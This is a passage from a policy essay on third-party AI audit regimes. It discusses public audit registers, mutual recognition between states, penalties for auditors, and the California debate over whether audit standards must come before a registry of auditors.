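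**A public register** lets outsiders do some of the checking. It should include failed and abandoned audits and withdrawn certificates, because a list of passes alone makes every auditor look the same. If one firm passes 98% of its clients and the others about 70%, somebody should ask why, although that firm may just have better clients. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which a federal centre would receive the results of audits of frontier developers every six months and publish summaries. Aggregate summaries would probably hide differences between audit firms unless the centre also published figures for each one.

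To address New York's problem, the register would need a second list for companies that use an automated tool but have concluded that the law doesn't cover it, with a sentence or two explaining why. An employer could still lie, but if it used a tool and appeared on neither list, an inspector could prove a breach.

Under **mutual recognition**, one authority accepts an audit done for another. This addresses an objection from the trade association TechNet, which warned that California was adding to a patchwork of state schemes and cited a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot in Connecticut. The California Assembly's privacy committee (2026), in its July analysis of SB 813, proposed that the state accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements if they also met California's own. Without that condition, companies would get their audits wherever the auditors were most lenient. Authorities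 should compare results on a shared sample before they recognise each other's audits, and repeat the comparison every few years.

**Penalties for auditors** work best against conduct that an honest auditor can avoid, such as inventing test results, hiding a conflict of interest or keeping no records. They work badly when auditors simply disagree. Two auditors disagreed on ten of 50 tools (kappa 0.52). If a regulator fined one of them for each disagreement, both would soon refuse difficult clients or qualify every conclusion so heavily that it was useless.

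These remedies mostly improve existing audits. To reach companies that never had one, the authority has to look for them. New York could start by asking a random sample of large employers to show how they screen applicants. If it checked 100 employers and found that 12 had wrongly treated themselves as exempt, it would have its first estimate of how common this is, which three years of complaints have not provided.

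### Whether standards have to come first

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, the bill that created the state's registry of AI auditors, arguing that the profession had no objective standards. Its representative told a state Senate committee that a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of the hearing, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). In a letter with other business groups, the chamber described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

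Part of this objection is hard to answer, because buyers tend to read an entry in a state register as a sign of approval, much as website visitors trusted privacy seals. If the state lists good and bad auditors together, the bad ones gain more. Once people learn that a registered auditor passed a dangerous tool, they may stop trusting the careful auditors too.

The reply is that nobody can write good standards without audits to learn from. The committee's analysis quotes Anthropic, which argued in 2024 that it wasn't obvious what AI systems should be tested against and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime". New York's experience supports this view. Its law was narrow and poorly enforced, but it made employers publish their audits, and Gerchick and colleagues and the comptroller needed those publications to show what was wrong with the audits. The EU tried to have its standards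 ready first, and had to postpone its high-risk rules when the standards were late.

Both sides also have interests at stake. The chamber's members include companies that would have to pay for audits, and demanding complete standards can delay a requirement for years. Anthropic wants rules that would also bind its competitors, and has since called for mandatory testing of frontier models.

California partly accepted the objection by passing SB 813 alongside the registry, so that the state would also develop standards. The chamber still argued that the seven-member commission in the July version of SB 813 couldn't know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, while established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. The committee suggested working groups for individual subjects, and the July version of the bill allowed voluntary pilots to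 test whether a standard worked.

Pilots are the most promising way to combine the two positions. The state could have three registered firms audit the same ten tools under a draft standard, publish where they disagreed, and rewrite the clauses that caused the disagreements before any company has to rely on the results. Until then, each registry entry should carry a warning that the state has recorded the auditor's details but has not checked the quality of its work.
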